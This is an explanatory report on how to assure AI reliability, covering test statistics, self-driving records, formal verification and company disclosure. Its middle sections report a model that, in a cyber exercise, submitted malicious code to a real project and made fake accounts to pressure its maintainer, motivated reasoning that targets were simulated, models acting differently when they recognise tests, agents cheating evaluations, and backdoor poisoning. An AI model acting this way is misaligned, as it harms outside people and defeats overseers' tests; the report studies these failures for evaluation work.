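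Testing can go much faster if a system receives few inputs in use and a computer can try them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a day would take only about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbots have some of this advantage because a tester can put thousands of questions to them at once, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right.

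The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly modest conclusion in 1993, which Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, restates. After a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, a tester can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t₀. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of surviving t more hours is

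t₀ / (t₀ + t)

1,000 hours of testing without a failure would support a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000.

Rare faults are the main difficulty. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

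A system may be far more reliable than engineers can show before release. Littlewood notes that service records confirmed engineers' claims about recent civil aircraft, but engineers who were no less competent were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Human drivers set a much easier standard than aviation's target. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. For a confidence level C and a failure rate F per mile, the distance is

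n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

This gives 275 million miles, as does the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That calculation assumes the cars kill nobody. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrived.

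A critique on the website Driverless Future calls the argument untenable, mainly on the grounds that different kinds of crash are correlated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so developers can learn a good deal about its safety long before it has driven 275 million miles. According to the critique, miles are also a poor unit because developers can accumulate them on easy roads. Interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of the fatal crashes.

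The critique also points out that RAND counted deaths where it should have counted fatal crashes, although correcting this raises the requirement slightly, to 291 million miles. Finally, it argues that a fleet's failure rate is not constant, because after one car crashes, the developer can repair the fault in every car or take them all off the road. Waiting too long to release a safer car also leads to deaths that the car could have prevented.

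It is reasonable to expect minor and fatal crashes to be correlated, but predicting deaths from minor crashes requires knowing how closely the two are related in self-driving cars. Nobody can measure that before the cars have driven a great distance. Repairs may also introduce new faults. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last repair.

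### What Waymo's record adds

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 180 injury crashes, which Waymo calculates is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 Waymo calculates for human drivers. An independent analysis of about 50 million miles, described in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

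These figures give the critique some support, since serious and less serious crashes both fell sharply. But injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. A developer could not safely assume that a drop in one type of crash would bring an equal drop in another.

The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not answer RAND's question. RAND's figure assumes a fleet with no deaths, while Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also compared its cars with people driving on surface streets in particular areas, whereas RAND used the national death rate.

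Most importantly for assurance before release, the evidence came largely from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation". It decides whether to release each software version through a separate process that includes a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software. People driving in these areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash before its own record showed that it was no worse than those drivers. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March, when its total was over 220 million (Quartz, 2026), and the end of June. At that rate it could cover 14 million miles in about a month, but only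 after Waymo had put the new version on the road.

A good record may also reveal little about performance in unfamiliar conditions. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison cannot show how the cars would perform on them. It also cannot show how the cars would handle snow because, as Waymo notes, the cities in its data get hardly any.

Crash statistics also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving into a closed road without hitting anything. Waymo's record is strong evidence about how often its cars injure people on city streets, but it cannot establish that the cars will never do something, such as enter a closed road.

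### What the rule of three takes for granted

Besides independent trials, the rule depends on four assumptions:

- The test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.
- The system stays the same.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

Even intensive testing can fail to show that a system is as reliable as required. Littlewood describes the evaluation of software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The tests were not statistically representative of the demands it would face, so engineers could not simply use a formula to calculate the failure rate from the results. Experts considered the tests alongside other evidence and agreed that together they supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000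 demands, which turned out to be enough after a review of the wider plant.

The housing office could make the same mistake by testing the assistant with tidy questions, when caseworkers misspell words and leave out important facts. For an AI agent, test results also depend on the time and computing power allowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear. An agent that fails a dangerous task in a short test might complete it in a longer one.

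The system may also change after the test, as some have because of providers' updates and server faults. If the housing office's checkers noticed only half of the assistant's mistakes, a clean result would support a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. Agents can make failures harder to notice by cheating, because a tester who checked only whether an agent had completed the task would count a successful cheat as a pass. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of models' cybersecurity capabilities.

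### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a brake or a memory chip, a language model can detect that it is being tested, because its input may contain clues. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but fails at rate p in the remaining tests and in ordinary use. The testers would see failures at a rate of only (1 − a)p. After n tests without a failure, the limit on the failure rate in use would be

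p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − a))

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is about 0.3% if it recognised none of the tests and about 3% if it recognised 90% of them. If it recognised every test, the results put no limit on that rate. Testers usually do not know what share of the tests the model recognised.

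Hiding a test from the system being tested is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026),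 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied realistic responses to its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits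 of its task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or preparations for one, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, three of the five showed little or no gap between their answers and their actions. Still, an evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 what would be harmful would have been misled about what it would do.

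Mythos 5 often gave poor evidence for its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons that the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training rewarded models for completing tasks. But they had no access to the training process and consider their evidence for this explanation indirect.

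### Why a lower attack rate may not mean a safer model

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, running each several times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not, they looked in its written reasoning for the main reason.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
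|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

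By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's clean record in 300 runs supports an upper limit of about 1% in challenges like these. However, the 300 runs consisted of 100 challenges run three times each. If all the runs of a challenge tended to end the same way, there were effectively 100 trials, and the limit would be closer to 3%.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model might overcome them, and OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test was due to end.

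The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, showed much more awareness on both measures. They may have learned to respect the limits of a task or become better at recognising this kind of test.

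Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Measurements of test awareness cannot settle the disagreement. A model may suspect a test without writing this down, so the 2% could be too low, and asking a model about the purpose of a test may itself make it suspect one.

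A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also bias results in the other direction, because it may attack targets more readily if it concludes that they are not real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

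### From the test to ordinary use

These percentages don't estimate how often a model attacks people in ordinary use. Every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge that began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers had switched off safeguards that stop some cyberattacks. The housing office could not infer from these percentages how often an assistant would invent a benefit rule or misuse a claimant's record.

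A single failure in a test can still disprove a claim that no number of clean runs could prove, such as the claim that a model will never attack someone outside its task. Clean runs are even weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test.

In July, Mythos 5 reasoned that the target of its attack was simulated, but the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of internal traffic, when they were doing real work.

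## Can mathematical proof give a guarantee where testing cannot?

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, and a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, whether or not the input looks like a test.

Take the shop whose payment program limits refunds to £50. Suppose the program follows two rules:

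- If a request is for more than £50, pay nothing.
- Otherwise, pay the amount requested.

A request above £50 results in a payment of £0, and any other request results in a payment of at most £50, so no payment can exceed £50. A tester who tried 300 amounts could have missed a fault that affects only one amount, but the proof covers every amount.

A formal proof is an argument in which every step is precise enough for a computer to check. Formal verification uses such proofs to show that a program meets its specification. A proof about a real program must cover many cases, so engineers rely on proof assistants, programs that help them construct a proof and then check it.

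### A verified operating-system kernel

The best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the program that controls which other programs may use a computer's memory and devices, so a fault in it can endanger everything that runs on it. The proofs show that seL4's code meets its specification. The seL4 project points out that the proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

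The proofs seem to have made a practical difference. DARPA, an American military research agency, had attackers try to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, that used verified components. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack.

Still, the proofs depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

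- The hardware works as the formal model describes, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, which programmers wrote directly in the processor's instructions, are correct. (The figure is for ARM processors.)
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored translations of memory addresses.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel and put it in the right initial state.
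- No other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The project knows that this is false, because a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

The proof also relies on the developers' judgement about which conditions keep the kernel's own use of memory safe, and the proof checker cannot detect any they missed.

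On some processors the proof covers the final machine instructions, so users do not have to trust the compiler, the kind of program that contributed to one of Anthropic's bugs in 2025. But a cosmic ray that changes a number in memory can still make the kernel misbehave. The proof still depends on the layers below the kernel, but it leaves people with a short list of assumptions to check by other means instead of thousands of lines of code.

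### What Rice's theorem forbids

Some writers argue from the theory of computing that AI can never be fully predictable. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* includes incomputability among five reasons why complete control of highly advanced AI is unattainable. One of the best-known results about incomputability is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

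To see why, suppose a method could always determine whether a program will ever pay out more than £50. Take any program P that makes no payments, and write a new program that runs P and then pays £100. The new program pays more than £50 exactly when P finishes. So the method could also be used to determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

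The theorem does not rule out proving something about a particular program, as the seL4 developers did. A general method can also work on many programs and return "unknown" for the rest. Programmers can also write a program so that it is easier to verify.

The theorem also does not prevent a complete check of a trained network with fixed weights. Such a network performs a limited number of calculations on each input, and a computer can represent only a finite number of inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But this would usually take far too much computation. Even small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, allow 256⁷⁸⁴ inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

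Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it always matches or exceeds human capability. The result does not rule out an assistant that makes no false claims but declines some questions that a person could answer, and such an assistant might suit a housing office well.

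### Proving a bound on a tiny network

Verifiers for neural networks avoid trying every input by working with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a network helps to keep a car in its lane. The input x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The network has two neurons of a common type, called ReLU, which output the number they receive if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

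h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees. The engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can carry the range of x through the network:

- x is between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1.
- −x is also between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
- y is the sum of the two, so it is between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows for both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range:

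- If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ = 0 and y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and y is at most 1.

So the correction never exceeds 1 degree for any x in the range. But every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers calculate tighter bounds first to rule out huge numbers of cases together.

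### From aircraft to image classifiers

Reluplex, a verification method that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early milestone. They applied it to 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had only 300 neurons and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues recount in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some did not finish.

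Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems. One of them asks whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions. If a and b are each 0 or 1, one neuron is enough to express the condition "a or b":

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

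This equals 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. A network can combine many such conditions so that its output reaches 1 only if they all hold. Proving that the output stays below 1 then amounts to proving that no combination of answers works. As with Rice's theorem, the result applies to methods that must handle every case, and many networks are much easier to verify than the worst ones.

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verifiers. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 cases, and the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place program, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

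Many of the cases involved checking whether small changes to an image could alter its label. Others involved checking whether a controller would keep a drone stable, or whether a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life would stay within an expected range. The largest network had 138 million weights, a thousandth as many as a language model with 138 billion. Two of the image classifiers used the transformer design, as language models do, but neither had more than 76,000 weights.

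The 94% applies only to the cases chosen for the competition, not to networks in general. The competing teams voted on which sets of cases to include in the main track. The people who proposed the cases had simplified some of the networks to make verification manageable, and had also removed some easy cases.

Proofs about images are usually local, meaning that each covers small changes to one particular image and does not extend to new photos. One classifier described by Ladner and colleagues labelled 83.5% of test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if no colour value changed by more than 2 parts in 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

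Verifiers can be wrong too. In a competition between verifiers, the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample from the winner and 94 from the program in fourth place. For most cases nobody knew the right answer beforehand, so a false proof could go unnoticed if no other program found a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. A property that holds only narrowly in exact arithmetic may therefore fail when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to supply a proof that another program can check.

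### Stating the right property

The claim about images is easy to write down. If x is the original image, ε is the largest permitted change and x′ is any altered version, the specification is:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x)

The formula does not require the label to be right. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of this property shows only that it will keep making the same mistake when the picture changes slightly.

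Nobody can yet write "treats claimants fairly" in a form that a verifier can check. The city could specify that changing only a claimant's recorded sex must never change the decision, but a model could meet that requirement and still disadvantage women by giving weight to a history of part-time work. The city could instead require equal error rates for men and women, though a system might meet either requirement without the other. A verifier can check whether a system meets the chosen definition, but not whether that definition captures what claimants are owed.

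Even the proof about refunds leaves such a gap. The specification limits each payment separately, so a customer who asks for £50 twice receives £100. If the shop wanted a limit per customer, it should have specified and proved that instead.

Specifications are even harder to write for language. One set of contest cases used small networks that classify sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. The researchers wanted a sentence to keep its classification when rephrased. They generated rephrasings, turned each into a list of numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. Such a box is easy to define, but it may leave out natural rephrasings that the researchers did not generate.

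### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend guarantees from what a program outputs to what then happens in the world. A guaranteed safe system would have three additional parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
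- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model might describe the road, the weather and how other drivers and pedestrians could behave. The specification would be a set of driving rules. While the car drove, monitors would check that conditions still matched the model, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not. Engineers could state the safety rule for the whole car, so they would not have to define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

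This approach can work even if nobody can read the AI's weights, because the verifier may check each output instead of the model that produced it. The Airlock program of Ciliberto and colleagues checks an agent's actions in a similar way.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. Developers could also choose a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

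The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model, whose errors can add up over many steps just as an agent's do. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a correct proof that the system is safe for 1,000 steps in the model guarantees only about a 37% chance that it is safe in reality.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on complete systems of rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Dickson adds that even with the rules, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Similarly, *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not even know what much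 of human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include uncertainty. It can list everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do, and the car must then be safe in every case. This method is sound, but if the list includes stepping into the road at any moment, the car may have to crawl past every pavement.

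They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a model good enough to make one plan succeed may not be good enough to show that no plan can cause harm.

They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a vague assurance. But making the assumptions explicit does not make them true, and Dickson questions whether anyone can establish that they are.

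The dispute matters less where the relevant part of the world is small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving, for instance, that nobody can log in to a machine without the correct credentials. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that more ambitious world models "remain challenging to construct". It also describes research on turning part of what a model has learned into ordinary, verified code. It compares this to a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their own mother.

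### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's actions.

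The programme has since changed course. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

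ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

ARIA dropped parts of the plan before trying them, so these changes do not show that the original idea was impossible. But the programme now concentrates on an area where people can write good specifications, so its successes may provide little evidence about whether anyone can verify an AI's effects on society.

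### If proofs become cheap

Verifying a large program by hand has taken so much skilled labour that few organisations have attempted it. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, but ARIA's projects are still testing whether this makes it practical to verify software in wide use. People do not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate checker rejects any invalid step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

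If proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Suppose the housing office asks an AI to write a benefit calculator and prove that it never pays a household more than it is owed. A program that pays everyone nothing satisfies that specification, so the checker would accept the proof. An official would notice this immediately, but might not notice if the program wrongly rejected claims from households with an unusual combination of circumstances.

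AI could also help with specifications by looking for cases in which two proposed definitions disagree, or by asking officials whether a strange result is what they intended. Officials would then find some mistakes before a claimant did. However, a specification also includes choices about acceptable risk and about whose interests come first when they conflict. A better theorem prover does not settle these choices, which Ammann's programme treats as questions for the people affected.

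Easily produced proofs could still be very useful to the housing office. It could require proof that the benefit calculator follows the regulations as officials have formalised them, and that the software never sends claimants' records to an unapproved address. But nobody knows how to state mathematically that the assistant always understands what a caseworker means, so the office could not require a proof of that. And since the office would not have produced the proofs itself, it would need good reason to believe that they applied to the software it was running.

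## What do organisations keep secret about their AI systems, and why?

The integrator or the provider may decline to share evidence that the housing office needs about its software. Two surveys of what AI companies publish give an idea of how common such secrecy is.

### What thirteen companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they make public about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition and covers 13 companies. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, such as stating the size of its training data. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed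 on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

The final average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, the computing used for training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, and 26% for computing.

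Gaps in disclosure also make it harder to rely on a company's tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model may reproduce an answer from its training data, so without this information outsiders cannot tell how well a score predicts performance on new questions. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

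The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published weights and scored 32, 31 and 26.

### Has secrecy increased?

The average score fell by 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four companies new to the index in 2025 averaged only 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 49, down 5 or 6 points from the year before. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

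Even for these nine, the two years are hard to compare. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter, so a company that could once earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier. For one, companies had to disclose only their five largest sources of data. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers prepared them in 2025. Reports prepared by the researchers tend to score about half as much, partly because companies use their own reports to release new information.

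Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped answering much the same question. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. Several companies have become more secretive, but the 17-point fall exaggerates the change across the industry.

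### What the makers of agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 45 fields for each of 30 prominent AI agents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all 30 agents, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%). The developers were evidently much more willing to describe what their products do than how they had checked that those products were safe.

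Only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, a customer could at best read an evaluation of the underlying model. This is weaker evidence, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that gives sensible advice about deleting files might still delete the wrong ones when it has access to a computer.

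Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, which means many of their makers depend on another company for information about the most important component. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses set up their own agents. Those businesses cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything they will use the tool for. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the tool's security, but not how the firm tested it or what it found.

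Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents. A field may therefore be empty because the developer did a thorough evaluation but never published it. The researchers invited the developers to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

### Why companies withhold information

Companies often cite competition as a reason for secrecy. Anthropic described the information covered by 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index as proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's size and design, could reveal its methods to rivals. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A valuable training method can easily meet these conditions.

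Wan and colleagues argue that companies largely choose how much to disclose, since IBM disclosed nearly everything they asked about. IBM and Writer also published what their models had cost, information that Google considers highly confidential. However, IBM put the cost of its model at only about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness. A company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals might lose more by disclosing its methods.

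Companies also keep secrets to limit their legal risk. Copyright holders have sued several developers over their training data, and a list of sources could help them prove their case. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests could also help injured customers sue, whereas good capability results help to sell the product. This may partly explain why twelve companies published capability results but only four published risk results.

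Security can be a stronger reason. Google says details of its training data could help attackers poison that data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with just 250 documents, and this would be easier for an attacker who knew which websites a provider collects. Detailed descriptions of a safety filter could also help people get around it. But security does not justify withholding everything. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn a point in the index.

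Some organisations fear that people will game a system if they know how it works. If the housing office published the signals it used to detect fraud, a dishonest claimant could avoid them. Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed system can serve its purpose. Someone who pays off an overdraft to improve their credit score also becomes a safer borrower. People cannot change other facts, such as their past record, at will. Signals that are poor proxies for what the system is meant to detect are the easiest to game. If the office took low water use as a sign that nobody lived at an address, a dishonest claimant could leave a tap running. Improving the detector would then be better than hiding it. Secrecy makes more sense for test questions, because developers could train a model on published questions and make its test score meaningless.

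### State secrecy

In *Cracking AI Secrecy*, Curtin and Fia (2025) distinguish private secrecy from political secrecy, using migration control in the European Union as their test case. A company may want to protect its commercial interests, while a public agency may withhold information on grounds of public security. When the agency buys its technology from the company, both can apply to the same system. For example, Frontex, the EU's border agency, refused to release a report on the crash of one of its drones after consulting the contractor, which also opposed disclosure.

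A border agency has good reason not to publish details that would help people evade its checks. But an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog notes that secrecy can also shield administrations from scrutiny and criticism, and even conceal a technology's existence.

The legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow if people know that someone is withholding information from them, and deep if they do not know the secret exists. A shallow secret is easier to challenge. Travellers who know that an algorithm assessed their application can ask how it works and complain if the agency refuses to answer, but those who have never heard of the algorithm have no reason to ask.

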